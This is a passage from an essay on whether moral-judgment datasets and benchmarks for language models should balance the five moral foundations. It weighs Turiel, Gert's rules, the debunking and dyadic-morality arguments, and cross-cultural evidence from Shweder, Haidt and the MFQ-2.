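Several researchers have instead written their own scenarios to cover the foundations. The simplest approach is to write the same small number for each. *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments* (2026), which compares models' quick answers with their answers after extended reasoning, uses 100 scenarios, 25 of which cover the foundations, five each. The experimenter wrote them all. With five items, one different answer changes a foundation's score by 20 points, and the standard error at 60% accuracy is about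 22 points. Writing equal numbers ensures that sanctity is included, but five items give very little evidence of how well a model handles it.

The Moral Foundations Vignettes include more cases, with 32 for care and 16 or 17 for each of the other foundations, including liberty. Their creators wanted each vignette to violate a single foundation, so they kept one only if at least 60% of respondents chose the intended foundation as the main reason the act was wrong and fewer than 20% chose any one of the others.

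Everyday moral situations seldom involve just one foundation. The creators mostly used strangers in the care cases and avoided close-knit groups in the fairness cases, to keep loyalty out of both. They left out churches, crosses and flags because people might hold these sacred for reasons that belong to another foundation. A quarrel between sisters over who looks after their mother could easily involve three foundations, so it would probably have been left out too. Respondents also rated the acts in the vignettes as fairly uncommon. On a scale from 0 to 4 for how often they saw or heard of such acts, the averages for the different groups ranged from 0.7 to 1.7.

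The oddest cases tend to be about sanctity, though care scenarios in psychology can be strange too, such as one in which someone sticks a pin into the palm of a child they don't know. *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025), which gave the vignettes to models, prints one example for each foundation. The fairness example is a student copying answers in an exam. The sanctity example is a man who has sex with a frozen chicken before cooking it for dinner. If a model handles the exam case better, the reason could be the foundation or the strangeness of the chicken case.

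Language models can now produce balanced cases in large numbers. Jotautaitė, Phuong and colleagues (2025), in *From Stability to Inconsistency*, had GPT-4o write more than 2,500 dilemmas, each with six possible actions, one for each foundation including liberty. They told it to make the actions equally compelling and to avoid words that named the foundations. GPT-4o then scored the dilemmas against 20 questions about quality, and the researchers kept the best 1,079. One researcher checked a tenth of the dilemmas by hand and agreed with over 92% of GPT-4o's ratings.

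In principle, this design gives each foundation the same number of chances. But the care option represented its foundation adequately in 1,068 of the 1,079 dilemmas, while the loyalty option did so in only 821 and the sanctity option in only 803. Jotautaitė and colleagues say that some foundations are easier to illustrate clearly. This is a problem for a test of moral preferences, because a model might reject the sanctity option for being far-fetched. Real dilemmas also rarely offer a separate course of action for each foundation. Someone deciding whether to move a parent into a nursing home may have only two options, both of which can be defended on grounds of care.

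Yan and colleagues had GPT-4o rewrite each of the 116 vignettes ten times with new people and places, which gave them 1,160 scenarios. An image generator then illustrated the scenarios, and the researchers added a speech bubble for the main character. In the illustration for a vignette about a boy laughing at an amputee on the subway, for instance, the boy says "Haha! Look at him!" The current version of their benchmark, MM-MoralBench, has 320 scenarios for care, 160 for loyalty and 170 for each other foundation.

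Its results are a real example of the weighting problem. GPT-5 scored 82.7% on care, 90.8% on fairness, 69.7% on loyalty, 72.4% on authority and 63.6% on sanctity. The average of these scores is 76% if they are weighted equally, but 81% if they are weighted by the frequencies from the phone study.

The number of scenarios makes the benchmark look more precise than it is. The 160 loyalty scenarios are variations on 16 situations, and a model that misjudges one version will often misjudge the others. If the correlation between a model's results on two versions of the same situation were 0.5, ten versions would carry about as much information as 1.8 independent cases, since 10 / (1 + 9 × 0.5) ≈ 1.8. The 160 scenarios would then be equivalent to about 29 independent cases, and the standard error at 60% accuracy would be 9 percentage points instead of 4. The speech bubbles also make the scenarios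 less realistic, because people who do wrong in real life seldom say so as clearly.

Researchers could avoid much of this artificiality by balancing real cases instead of inventing new ones. Participants in the phone study described about 184 events that coders classed as loyalty, 199 as sanctity and 214 as authority, along with far more about care and fairness. Drawing 180 from each foundation would give 900 events that people experienced, though all would come from North America. If a model were 60% accurate, the standard error for each foundation would be under 4 percentage points.

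## The view that care and fairness are what morality is about

Researchers who write equal numbers of test cases for each foundation assume that all five belong to morality. Some psychologists and philosophers disagree. If loyalty, authority and sanctity matter only when somebody gets hurt or cheated, the usual datasets have roughly the right contents, and a balanced test gives too much space to manners and taboos. There are several arguments for this position, and not all of them are compatible.

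### Moral rules and conventions

Elliot Turiel limited the moral domain to welfare, justice and rights, and contrasted it with convention. A convention is a rule that a group could change, such as a school's dress code. To find out how children tell the two apart, Turiel and his colleagues asked them whether an act would be all right if a teacher allowed it or if a school had no rule against it. Children tend to answer that hitting someone would still be wrong, but that wearing pajamas to class would be fine if the teacher agreed.

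Sousa and Piazza (2014), in *Harmful transgressions qua moral transgressions*, summarize Turiel's claim, drawn from such studies, that people regard harmful acts as wrong whatever an authority says and wherever the acts take place, and that this makes them moral violations. According to Schein and Gray (2018), in *The Theory of Dyadic Morality*, both children and adults use the presence of a suffering victim to distinguish immoral acts from merely unconventional ones.

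A dataset maker who accepted this distinction could drop many rules of thumb as etiquette. Clausen and colleagues drew a similar line when they chose datasets for their survey, reasoning that impolite behavior is not the same as immoral behavior. But Turiel's question does not divide the foundations as neatly as his definition suggests. The table applies the question to the five examples that Forbes and colleagues wrote for their annotators. The answers are guesses about what most people would say, not survey results.

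| Foundation | Example | Still wrong if the person in charge allowed it? |
|---|---|---|
| Care | Telling someone that another person is better looking | Yes, it still hurts |
| Fairness | Copying another student's exam answers | No, if the teacher lets everyone copy |
| Loyalty | A cheerleader booing her own team | Perhaps, since the players may still feel let down |
| Authority | Walking off while your boss is talking | No, if the boss doesn't mind |
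| Sanctity | Peeing in a crowded public pool | Yes, the other swimmers are still in the water |

Authority rules do badly on Turiel's question almost by definition, because a duty to defer to someone usually lapses when that person waives it. But the fairness example also fails, while the sanctity example passes. The question might therefore justify including fewer authority rules, but it gives no general reason to prefer fairness to sanctity.

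A deeper problem is that Turiel's account includes both a subject matter (welfare, justice and rights) and a way of responding (judging the act wrong everywhere, whatever the authorities say), and a belief can fit one without the other. A Catholic may believe that throwing a consecrated wafer in the trash would be wrong even if the bishop allowed it. This is a moral belief if judged by the response, but not if judged by the subject matter, unless somebody's welfare or rights are at stake.

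*Representations of moral violations* uses this gap to try to reconcile Turiel's theory with moral foundations theory. It distinguishes the features that people ascribe to moral violations from the acts they count as moral violations. People could agree widely about the features and still disagree, in predictable ways, about the acts. If that is right, Turiel discovered what it is like to treat an act as morally wrong, but his findings don't settle whether desecrating a wafer is morally wrong.

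### Gert's ten rules and MoralChoice

The philosopher Bernard Gert's definition is easier to turn into a dataset. He defined morality as a public system of rules whose purpose is to lessen harm. Five of his ten rules forbid killing, causing pain, disabling people, and depriving them of freedom or pleasure. Four more forbid deceiving, cheating, breaking promises and breaking the law, and the last requires people to do their duty.

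Scherrer, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Moral Beliefs Encoded in LLMs*, built a dataset called MoralChoice from these rules. Each scenario offers two actions, at least one of which breaks a rule. There are two kinds of scenario:

- In 687 scenarios, one action is clearly better, such as slowing down for a pedestrian instead of hitting them. GPT-4 wrote 1,142 drafts. The researchers removed duplicates and incoherent drafts, and then kept those in which a majority of three annotators saw a clear answer.
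- In 680 scenarios, neither action is clearly better. The researchers wrote 100 of these by hand, ten for each rule, and used an OpenAI model to produce more in the same style. They then weeded out duplicates and incoherent ones.

The mix of concerns in MoralChoice therefore starts from a definition rather than from Reddit posts or annotators' ideas. *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?* (2026) attaches a value to each of Gert's rules, labelling promise-keeping as loyalty and obeying the law as authority. No rule corresponds to sanctity. By that labelling, 20 of the 100 handwritten scenarios concern a binding foundation, or 30 if duty also counts as binding. This is close to the binding share in daily events and on r/AmItheAsshole, although the model-written scenarios may have changed the final proportions.

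The overlap with loyalty and authority is also smaller than the labels suggest. In one ambiguous scenario, your best friend at work has won a promotion by taking credit for a colleague's contributions, and you can tell the colleague or keep quiet. Under Gert's rules, the friendship itself is no reason to keep quiet, and you could only object that telling would hurt your friend or break a promise. In another scenario, a terminally ill mother in constant pain asks for help to die. Annotators who believe that life is sacred can tick "do not kill", but they can't record that reason under the rules. Sexual infidelity counts as cheating and therefore as fairness, though many spouses would call it a betrayal.

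Scherrer and colleagues at least publish their definition, so a critic can read the ten rules and see what they omit. Many dataset makers don't publish theirs. Of the 45 datasets that Clausen and colleagues surveyed, eight had no stated theory of morality, and another nine had a named theory but no explanation of it.

Clausen and colleagues also distinguish between datasets that describe how people judge and datasets that set a standard for how a model should judge. A definition like Gert's can justify an imbalance only in a dataset that sets a standard. If the aim is to record what people condemn, a philosopher's opinion that they are wrong to condemn certain things is no reason to leave those things out. For three of the datasets, Clausen and colleagues could not tell which aim the makers had.

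### The debunking argument

A definition alone will not persuade someone who thinks that betraying one's country is wrong in itself. A debunking argument goes further by tracing the belief to a cause that has nothing to do with whether it is true. Applied to the binding foundations, it runs as follows:

1. Intuitions about sanctity come from disgust, intuitions about loyalty from favoritism toward one's own group, and intuitions about authority from a habit of deference.
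2. People would have these reactions whether or not the acts in question were really wrong.
3. A reaction that people would have either way is no evidence that an act is wrong.
4. Intuitions about loyalty, authority and sanctity therefore deserve little weight, and a dataset loses little by leaving them out.

The social psychologist John Jost comes close to this view in *An Interview with John Jost by Paul Rosenberg* (2015). He says that behaving ethically often means overcoming gut reactions that lead to nepotism, deference and acting on disgust. He adds that faithful obedience to group loyalty, authority and purity was a real cause of many of the worst atrocities in history, not just a pretext for them.

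But the second step applies to care and fairness too, so an evolutionary origin can't discredit sanctity without also discrediting them. Haidt and Graham propose evolutionary origins for care and fairness as well. Schein and Gray, who reject much of moral foundations theory, also think that protecting oneself and one's kin was probably a key motive in the evolution of morality. They mention rhesus monkeys that avoid pulling a chain for food if it shocks another monkey. Natural selection would have made parents hate the sound of their child's pain whether or not pain is morally bad.

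Defenders of the argument therefore need another difference between the foundations. They could say that care responds to suffering, which really is bad, while disgust responds to things like rotten meat. But care also responds to things that should make no difference. Schein and Gray cite research in which people's perceptions of suffering depended on the victim's race and on how many people were in pain.

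Another possible difference is impartiality, since everyone has a claim to care and fairness but loyalty favors some people over others. This argument begs the question, because a defender of loyalty denies that morality always requires impartiality. Care isn't especially impartial in practice either, since most parents would spend far more on their own child's broken arm than on a stranger's.

The atrocities don't support only one side of the argument, either. Schein and Gray describe how Anita Bryant, who campaigned against gay rights in the 1970s, warned that gay rights would endanger children and destroy families. The cereal maker John Harvey Kellogg approvingly quoted a claim that masturbation had done more damage to humanity than plague, war or smallpox. Both appealed to harm and were wrong about what causes it.

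The debunking argument works better against particular intuitions than against whole foundations. Rosenberg brings up appeals to "racial purity", which are easy to debunk because only disgust and prejudice support them. A duty to look after the parents who raised you is much harder to debunk, since gratitude and the parents' need for help also support it. A dataset maker who wanted to apply the argument honestly would have to judge each rule of thumb separately.

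Jost's position is also weaker than the conclusion in step 4. He says that, according to 24 centuries of Western philosophy, fairness and the avoidance of harm should take priority over loyalty, deference and purification. Even if philosophers agree as much as he says, a model will not learn that fairness to a colleague outranks loyalty to a friend from data in which nobody has a reason to protect the friend. On Jost's view, a good dataset would include many conflicts between the values he ranks higher and those he ranks lower.

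### Authoritarianism and the binding foundations

The debunking argument starts with a claim about psychology, which Jost and his colleagues have tried to support with research on personality. Two traits matter most. Right-wing authoritarianism is a tendency to submit to established authorities, follow convention and favor punishing those who don't. Social dominance orientation is a preference for some groups to rank above others.

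Jost tells Rosenberg that the moral differences between liberals and conservatives disappeared when Matthew Kugler, then a graduate student at Princeton, adjusted statistically for these traits. Kugler, Jost and Noorbaloochi then collected more data and published the results in 2014. In *Moral “foundations” as the product of motivated social cognition*, Strupp-Levitsky, Noorbaloochi and colleagues (2020) add that conservatives in the 2014 studies gave significantly less weight to care and fairness than liberals did. They object that moral foundations theorists dwell on conservatives' additional moral concerns and have never explained this deficit.

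*Mapping the connections between politics and morality* (2013) links the binding foundations to authoritarianism, and links care and fairness to people's views on equality, including low social dominance. *Moral values, social ideologies and threat-based cognition* (Morris and Stewart, 2022) reports a similar result among 157 people. Those who put more weight on care and fairness had less negative attitudes toward immigrants, and their lower social dominance scores statistically accounted for the link.

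Strupp-Levitsky and colleagues looked for the motives behind the foundations. They gave 225 New York University students questionnaires on the foundations and on several psychological needs. The table shows the correlations, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one.

| Trait | Care and fairness | Loyalty, authority and sanctity |
|---|---|---|
| Empathy | 0.38 | 0.07 |
| Need for closure (wanting firm answers) | 0.11 | 0.35 |
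| Need for cognition (enjoying hard thinking) | 0.09 | −0.32 |
| Death anxiety | 0.02 | 0.28 |
| Belief that the economic system is fair | −0.23 | 0.43 |

The contrast is clear, but the correlations are moderate. Squaring them shows that need for closure accounts for about 12% of the variation in binding scores, and empathy for about 14% of the variation in care and fairness scores. Other factors account for most of the differences between students. The sample is also narrow, since all the students attended one New York university.

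Some of the link with authoritarianism also comes from overlap between the questionnaires. The MFQ includes a statement that all children need to learn respect for authority, and scales of authoritarianism include statements about obedience. People who agree with one will tend to agree with the other, whatever the psychology behind it.

A more basic objection is that the motive for a belief doesn't determine whether the belief is right. Anxious people may be more likely to install smoke alarms, but smoke alarms are still a good idea. Empathy doesn't guarantee truth either, since a juror who pities a charming defendant may acquit him even if he is guilty.

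Strupp-Levitsky and colleagues anticipate part of this by citing research in which people who endorse the binding foundations were less likely to give to charity or report online hate speech, and more likely to condone unethical business practices. But giving to charity and reporting hate speech are matters of care and fairness, so the comparison favors people who value those foundations. The ranking might look different if researchers also counted visits to elderly parents or hours spent volunteering at a place of worship. Jost himself told Rosenberg that the evidence linking binding intuitions to actual discrimination was "mainly circumstantial".

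Moral priorities also shift with events. Strupp-Levitsky and colleagues describe surveys from before and after the London bombings of July 2005, in which people endorsed loyalty more strongly and fairness less strongly after the attack. Anyone who distrusts the rise in loyalty as a product of fear should equally distrust the fall in fairness. People may also have good reasons to value solidarity more when their city is under attack.

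The biggest limitation of this research for moral datasets is that it mostly explains answers to abstract statements. Blumenau and Lauderdale found that the left and right largely agree about concrete violations, including violations of sanctity. Authoritarianism may help explain why conservatives score higher on the MFQ, but it is a poor explanation for judgments that liberals share.

### Harm as the basis of every moral judgment

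Chelsea Schein and Kurt Gray also conclude that harm is central, but by a different argument. In their theory of dyadic morality, people condemn loyalty, authority and sanctity violations because those acts seem harmful too. The "dyad" is a pair of minds, an agent who acts intentionally and a vulnerable victim who suffers damage. The more clearly an act fits this pattern, the more immoral it seems. An act must also break a norm and provoke negative feelings to be judged immoral, but Schein and Gray think harm separates immoral acts from merely odd or unpleasant ones.

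Harm in this theory is whatever the person judging perceives as harm. A conservative and a liberal may disagree about chastity because the conservative thinks that casual sex damages people and the liberal doesn't. Gray has continued to develop the idea, most recently with Samuel Pratt in *Morality in our Mind and Across Cultures and Politics* (2025), which argues that moral judgments differ across cultures and politics but share this focus on harm, though cultures differ in what they see as harmful.

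In one experiment, participants read the sentence "The man intentionally gished the little girl, who cried." "Gished" is a made-up word, yet participants immediately judged that the man had done something immoral. They had to rely on the structure of the sentence, which contained an intentional agent, a vulnerable victim and a sign of suffering.

The result is good evidence that perceived harm is enough to make people condemn an act, but it can't show that condemnation always depends on harm. A harder test would use a sentence like "The soldier intentionally gished the flag." It would count against the theory if people condemned the soldier but, when asked right away, could not name anyone who was hurt. If they named the families of dead soldiers, that would support the theory.

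In another study, Schein and Gray asked people to give an example of something morally wrong, and more than 90% named a harmful act such as murder or abuse. This is probably relevant to ETHICS, whose crowdworkers also had to come up with clear wrongs. Scenarios collected this way are likely to involve a lot of harm. But the first example that comes to mind is a poor guide to the range of a category, since people rarely think first of unusual members, such as penguins among birds.

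If dyadic morality is right, the imbalance could come partly from labelling. For example, an annotator would probably put the Brahmin rule against a mourning son eating meat under sanctity. But according to Schein and Gray, believers think that eating meat interferes with the son's duty to purify his father and condemns the father's soul to suffer. An annotator who knew this could just as well label the rule as care.

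Suppose that 200 of 1,000 rules of thumb concern loyalty, authority or sanctity, and that annotators must choose one label per rule. If they see a victim in half of those 200 and label those rules as care, the binding share falls from 20% to 10%, even though the dataset still contains the same rules.

Relabelling cannot account for situations that were never collected, though. Schein and Gray compare the foundations to musical genres, which are names for kinds of music and not separate mechanisms in the brain. But a record store with no jazz is still missing that music, even if "jazz" is only a label. Likewise, if a dataset has no rules about mourning, classifying such rules as harm to the dead instead of sanctity does not add them.

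The theory also makes annotators' care labels harder to interpret. Schein and Gray say that people condemn what seems harmful and also start to see harm in what they already condemn. An annotator may therefore object to flag burning out of loyalty and only then decide that it hurts veterans. The care label would be sincere, but it wouldn't show that the objection began with loyalty.

Critics have asked whether a notion of harm this broad means anything. In Schein and Gray's account, the agent can be God or a corporation, the victim can be a soul or a future generation, and the damage can be "spiritual defilement". If every condemned act counts as harmful because the person condemning it perceives some damage, no case could refute the claim that morality is about harm.

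The theory does make some predictions that could fail. People should be angrier at a drug company that raises the price of a life-saving medicine itself than at one that sells the drug to another firm which then raises the price, because the seller's role in causing the harm is less clear. Schein and Gray cite research that found this. The theory fits other cases less easily. A drunk driver who gets home safely has hurt no one, and they answer that people imagine the crash that could have happened.

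In *Mindless, Harmless, and Blameworthy*, an early reply, Pizarro and Tannenbaum admired the theory's simplicity but doubted that it could explain several recent findings. *Which appraisals are foundational to moral judgment?* reports that judgments of injustice, impurity and disrespect for authority also contribute to how wrong an act seems, which would make harm an important part of moral judgment but not the whole of it.

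Even if the theory is true, what it implies for a dataset depends on how broadly harm is defined. If harm meant only injury and distress, a focus on it would justify a dataset full of hitting and insults, but Schein and Gray reject that narrow definition. Their broader one includes the damage that believers see in blasphemy and patriots see in desertion, so it gives no reason to leave those cases out. The theory is also about how people judge, not which acts are wrong. Gray told the Deseret News (2025), in an interview about his book *Outraged*, that he speaks as a moral psychologist, who studies how the mind works.

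Dyadic morality also undercuts the debunking argument. If people condemn the Brahmin son because they believe that his father will suffer, their judgment does not come from mere disgust, so the first step of the argument is false in this case. A skeptic can still reply that the dead do not suffer, but that is a disagreement about facts. People who hold the rule and people who reject it could agree that it is wrong to make one's father suffer.

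## The view that the datasets leave out a real part of morality

Schein and Gray interpret the Brahmin mourning rule as a rule against making a father suffer. Richard Shweder, who reported the rule, thought such rules showed that morality covers more than harm. If he was right, a moral dataset with little about duty, rank or purity leaves out part of morality, even if it matches North American life perfectly.

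### Three ethics from a temple town

For *Culture and moral development* (1987), Shweder, Mahapatra and Miller interviewed adults and children aged five to thirteen. They spoke to Brahmin and "Untouchable" families in Bhubaneswar, a Hindu temple town in eastern India, and to Christian and Jewish families in the neighborhood around the university in Chicago. They asked about acts that most people anywhere would condemn, such as ignoring an accident victim, and about local rules, such as the one in Bhubaneswar that forbids widows to eat fish.

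All the Indian groups, low-caste as well as Brahmin, treated rules about food, clothing and gender roles as universal moral obligations. The Americans regarded some of these rules as conventions.

Haidt and Graham explain that Shweder's ethics of autonomy, community and divinity each start from a different idea of what a person is. In the ethic of autonomy, a person is an individual with preferences. In the ethic of community, a person holds an office in a family, tribe or guild. In the ethic of divinity, a person is a soul living in a body, so what the body eats can matter morally.

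These ideas can lead to very different judgments of the widow's meal. In the ethic of autonomy, what she eats is her own business. In the ethic of community, she still has the duties of a wife. In the ethic of divinity, the wrong food can degrade her.

Elliot Turiel and two colleagues objected that Indians and Americans might agree that it is wrong to hurt a husband and disagree only about what happens when a widow eats fish. People in Bhubaneswar believed that fish stimulates a woman's sexual appetite, and that a widow who eats it will act on her urges and offend her dead husband's spirit. To answer this objection, researchers needed acts that people condemn even though they agree that nobody gets hurt.

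### Harmless offenses in Brazil and the United States

Haidt, Koller and Dias (1993), in *Affect, Culture, and Morality, or Is It Wrong to Eat Your Dog?*, wrote five short stories for this purpose:

- A woman cuts up an old national flag and cleans her bathroom with the rags.
- A man promises his dying mother that he will visit her grave every week, but then he is too busy.
- A car kills a family's dog, and the family cooks and eats it.
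- A brother and sister secretly kiss each other on the mouth, passionately.
- A man has sex with a dead chicken, then cooks it and eats it.

They interviewed 360 people in Philadelphia and two Brazilian cities, Porto Alegre in the wealthy south and Recife in the poor northeast. Each city had four groups of 30: university students, poorer adults of about the same age, and two groups of children aged 10 to 12, one from richer families and one from poorer families. The children did not hear the chicken story.

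After each story, the interviewer asked whether anyone was hurt and whether seeing the act would bother the interviewee. Two more questions tested for a moral judgment. The first was whether someone should stop or punish the person who did it. The second was whether, if people in one country often do this and people in another never do, both customs are fine or one of them is wrong. The table shows the adults' answers, averaged over the five stories.

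| City | Group | Stop or punish the person | Wrong in any country |
|---|---|---|---|
| Philadelphia | Students | 19% | 14% |
| Philadelphia | Poorer adults | 63% | 63% |
| Porto Alegre | Students | 34% | 29% |
| Porto Alegre | Poorer adults | 57% | 64% |
| Recife | Students | 35% | 26% |
| Recife | Poorer adults | 63% | 70% |

Answers differed more by class than by country. Within each city, students and poorer adults differed by 23 to 49 points, while people of the same class in different cities differed by at most 16. The Philadelphia students answered more like Brazilian students than like the people Haidt and colleagues stopped outside a McDonald's near the campus.

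Beliefs about harm do not explain the gap. Adults named a possible victim, usually the person who did the act, in 38% of their answers, and this figure did not differ significantly by city or class. In the answers where people said the act would bother them but hurt nobody, poorer Philadelphians still called it wrong in any country 60% of the time, compared with 10% for the students.

The Philadelphia comparison can't separate class from race, because all the students were white and all the poorer adults were Black. But everyone in the Porto Alegre sample was white, and the class gap there was still 35 points on the question about other countries. That question, however, may not pick out moral judgments for everyone. Among the poorer children in Recife, 87% also said that breaking a school's uniform rule was wrong in any country. They may have seen school rules as moral, or they may have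 wanted to sound well behaved.

Defenders of dyadic morality can reply that people sense harm they struggle to put into words. One child who condemned the woman with the flag hesitantly suggested that the rag might clog the drain. Haidt and colleagues think such people condemn the act first and then look for a victim.

The study is much better evidence for sanctity than for loyalty or authority. Three of its stories are about food or sex, and only the flag story is clearly about loyalty. The broken promise could be a violation of fairness or of a son's duty, and no character defies a living authority.

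Most of the Social-Chem-101 workers whose education is known had a bachelor's degree. If the class pattern found in 1993 still holds, hiring more people who never went to college might add more sanctity rules than hiring graduates in other countries would.

### Liberal morality as the exception

Haidt and Graham use evidence like this to argue that, if most societies build their morality on all five foundations, psychologists should explain why some moralities rest on fewer. Psychologists had instead asked why conservatives hold moral beliefs that have nothing to do with justice. Haidt and Graham suggest that markets, wealth, science, mobility and diversity produced the narrower morality, since people with different traditions cannot easily base shared rules on tradition.

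Haidt and Graham describe a neighbor who says that gay marriage will destroy society. To a liberal, this sounds like a warning that television cables emit waves that make people sterile. They support gay marriage and expect it to strengthen the institution of marriage, but they argue that the neighbor has a moral concern, and that a listener who recognizes only harm and fairness will mistake it for a delusion.

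They argue that researchers have the same blind spot. They coded the abstracts that the journal *Social Justice Research* published from 2002 to 2005. Fairness came up in 78% of them, care in 65%, authority in a third and sanctity in only one. A journal about social justice will naturally favor fairness, but the pattern was similar in a leading journal of social psychology, where 27% of the abstracts on morality mentioned loyalty, 18% authority and 15% sanctity. The articles also tended to treat loyalty as prejudice and hierarchy as oppression. Academics who design a moral dataset may bring the same habits to its instructions and examples.

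Haidt and Graham also offer a defense of authority that a liberal could accept. An institution that has lasted for centuries has probably met some human need, even one that nobody can name, so people should hesitate before abolishing it. They call such arguments "practical and ultimately utilitarian", which concedes a lot. If people should respect tradition only because it tends to make lives go better, then authority matters for the sake of welfare, and Turiel could agree.

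### The questionnaire in 19 populations

The Brazilian study covered three cities. For the MFQ-2, Atari and colleagues surveyed 3,902 people in 19 populations, about 200 in each. They chose participants who varied in age, gender and politics. Respondents rated from 1 to 5 how well statements described them. The table gives the average scores for seven of the populations.

| Population | Care | Equality | Proportionality | Loyalty | Authority | Sanctity |
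|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Egypt | 4.38 | 3.56 | 4.37 | 4.42 | 4.18 | 4.19 |
| Nigeria | 4.32 | 2.90 | 4.14 | 4.11 | 4.21 | 3.80 |
| Mexico | 3.77 | 2.87 | 3.80 | 3.78 | 3.94 | 2.81 |
| Russia | 3.96 | 3.24 | 4.27 | 3.87 | 3.68 | 3.25 |
| Ireland | 4.01 | 2.94 | 3.73 | 3.29 | 3.49 | 2.51 |
| New Zealand | 3.84 | 2.61 | 3.61 | 3.22 | 3.48 | 2.58 |
| Japan | 3.03 | 2.27 | 3.14 | 2.66 | 2.67 | 2.63 |

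In all 19 populations, loyalty and authority scored higher than equality. This is a problem for the view that equality is central to morality and obedience is marginal, but the wording of the equality items explains some of the gap. Several of them propose that everyone should have about the same amount of money, which many people who believe in equal treatment would reject. Care, by contrast, scored higher than loyalty in 15 populations and higher than authority in 16.

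Sanctity varied most with culture. Atari and colleagues used an index of each population's cultural distance from the United States, which correlated at 0.43 with sanctity, 0.25 with loyalty, 0.16 with care and 0.15 with authority. An American dataset is therefore more likely to misrepresent how much people elsewhere value sanctity than how much they value authority. Sanctity is also the only foundation for which the researchers advise caution in comparing scores, because people in different countries responded to its items differently. The least comparable item was the statement that the body is like a temple.

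Religion made a large difference too. Muslims averaged 3.94 for sanctity, Christians 3.21 and people with no religion 2.45.

The grouping into individualizing and binding foundations appears in American data, where people who score high on care tend to score high on equality, and the binding foundations form a separate cluster. In 16 of the 19 populations, however, all six foundations formed one cluster. The two groups are still useful for counting labels, but a Kenyan or a Russian may not experience duties to the group and kindness to individuals as two kinds of morality.

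These samples probably understate how much the binding foundations matter. PsyPost's *Decoding morality across cultures* (2024) quotes the researchers' warning that respondents were educated enough to complete the surveys online. In Brazil and Philadelphia, educated people had the narrowest morality.

### Loyalty and deference in 60 societies

Anthropologists' records cover people whom online questionnaires don't reach. In *Is It Good to Cooperate?*, Curry, Mullins and Whitehouse (2019) searched an archive of ethnographies for passages about morality in 60 societies, from small bands of hunter-gatherers to modern states. They were testing the theory that morality is a set of solutions to problems of cooperation. The theory predicts that seven kinds of behavior will count as good everywhere: helping family, helping one's group, returning favors, being brave, deferring to superiors, dividing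 disputed resources fairly and respecting property.

The researchers read 3,460 paragraphs and found 962 cases in which a society judged one of the seven behaviors good or bad. The judgment was favorable in 961. The exception came from Chuuk, in Micronesia, where people could admire someone for the nerve it took to steal openly. No society in the sample regarded group loyalty or deference to superiors as bad in general.

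The near-perfect score is partly a result of the method. Coders could count a mention of "family loyalty" as approval, and few writers use the word "loyalty" for something they consider bad. The coders also disagreed fairly often about whether a passage was relevant, although never about whether a judgment was favorable. The average society had evidence for 4.4 of the seven behaviors, and a lack of evidence doesn't show approval. Fair division turned up in fewer societies than any other behavior, partly because the researchers defined it narrowly and excluded general sharing.

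Even so, it would be hard to read these results and conclude that loyalty and deference are quirks of American conservatives.

Curry and colleagues deny that sanctity is a distinct part of morality, because moral foundations theorists have not explained how avoiding contamination helps people cooperate. Graham and colleagues would reply that food rules help people cooperate by marking who belongs to the group. Curry and colleagues also didn't look for sanctity in the ethnographies, so their results can't show that societies treat it as morally neutral. The work in Bhubaneswar and Brazil suggests that many don't.

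It may therefore be possible to accept two of the binding foundations, loyalty and authority, as parts of morality and reject the third, sanctity. But anyone who relies on this theory to do so also has to revise the other foundations. Curry and colleagues also reject care as a distinct category, because it lumps together help for relatives, friends and strangers, and they add bravery and property. A dataset built on their scheme would differ as much from Turiel's account of morality as from Haidt's.

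### Duties that may be genuine

This evidence shows that people believe they have duties of loyalty and obedience, but it doesn't show that they really have them. Curry and colleagues cite a survey in which 90 of 168 societies considered it legitimate for a family to avenge its members, and 38 considered it a moral duty. Few readers will conclude from this that they ought to avenge their own relatives.

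Some philosophers have argued for binding duties without appealing to how many people accept them. In *Relationships and Responsibilities* (1997), Samuel Scheffler argues that someone who values a friendship for its own sake sees the friend's needs as giving them reasons to act that a stranger's equal needs do not. He concludes that if people have good reason to value a relationship, they have special responsibilities to the other person in it, even if that person is a relative they never chose. A relationship they have no good reason to value, such as one built on abuse, creates no such responsibility.

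Michael Sandel makes a similar case for communities in *Justice* (2009), and tests it on two pairs of brothers. David Kaczynski suspected that his brother Ted was the Unabomber, who had killed three people with mail bombs, and went to the FBI. William Bulger, a prominent Massachusetts politician, refused to help the authorities find his brother Whitey, a gangster wanted for murder. Even someone who thinks Kaczynski was right and Bulger wrong can see that both faced a hard choice. Sandel argues that these choices were moral dilemmas only if loyalty to a brother has some moral weight, since otherwise Kaczynski's decision should have been as easy as reporting a stranger.

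The best-known argument for authority is in Joseph Raz's *The Morality of Freedom* (1986). Raz holds that an authority is legitimate for someone if they would do better at what they already have reason to do by following its instructions than by using their own judgment. A new nurse who wants to keep patients safe has reason to follow an experienced colleague's orders, even when the nurse would have guessed differently. On this view, authority is real but limited, so a father may have authority over a six-year-old's bedtime but not over the same child's marriage twenty years later.

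A skeptic could try to explain all these duties in terms of fairness or care. Perhaps children owe their parents gratitude as a matter of fairness, and perhaps the nurse should obey only because patients would otherwise get hurt. If these explanations work, some loyalty and authority labels would change, but a dataset would still need cases about sons and mothers.

The arguments for sanctity are less developed. Ronald Dworkin comes closest to a developed argument in *Life's Dominion* (1993), where he argues that liberals and conservatives both treat human life as sacred, meaning that it has value apart from anyone's interests, but disagree about what this requires. His argument might support rules about how to treat a corpse, but it gives little support to the rule against widows eating fish.

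### Recognizing, predicting and endorsing

There is also a political argument, which does not depend on whether any binding duty is genuine. Haidt and Graham urge researchers to recognize loyalty, authority and sanctity as moral concerns "even if they are not your moral concerns", because people who misunderstand their opponents cannot persuade them and because tolerance is itself a liberal value. They were writing for psychologists and activists, but the argument applies at least as well to an AI system whose users disagree with one another. Someone who asks such a system how to talk to a devout parent gets poor help if it dismisses the parent's objections as irrelevant.

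The argument leads to a modest recommendation. A dataset can serve three aims, which call for different labels. In an invented case, a family decides that its eldest daughter will leave her job and move in with her grandmother, who needs help. Nobody asks the daughter's brother, who lives closer, and the daughter refuses.

| Aim | Question for the label | Possible label | What would make it correct |
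|---|---|---|---|
| Recognizing a concern | What is morally at stake? | Care, fairness, loyalty, authority | People on both sides would accept the description |
| Predicting who holds it | Who would say she should go? | 70% of one group, 20% of another | It matches a survey of those groups |
| Endorsing it | Should she go? | Yes or no | A sound moral argument |

The first two labels don't settle the third question, because her aunt and her best friend could agree that loyalty is at stake and still give opposite advice. A dataset with only care and fairness labels would record the grandmother's needs and the brother's easy escape, but miss what the aunt means when she says that her niece has turned her back on the family.

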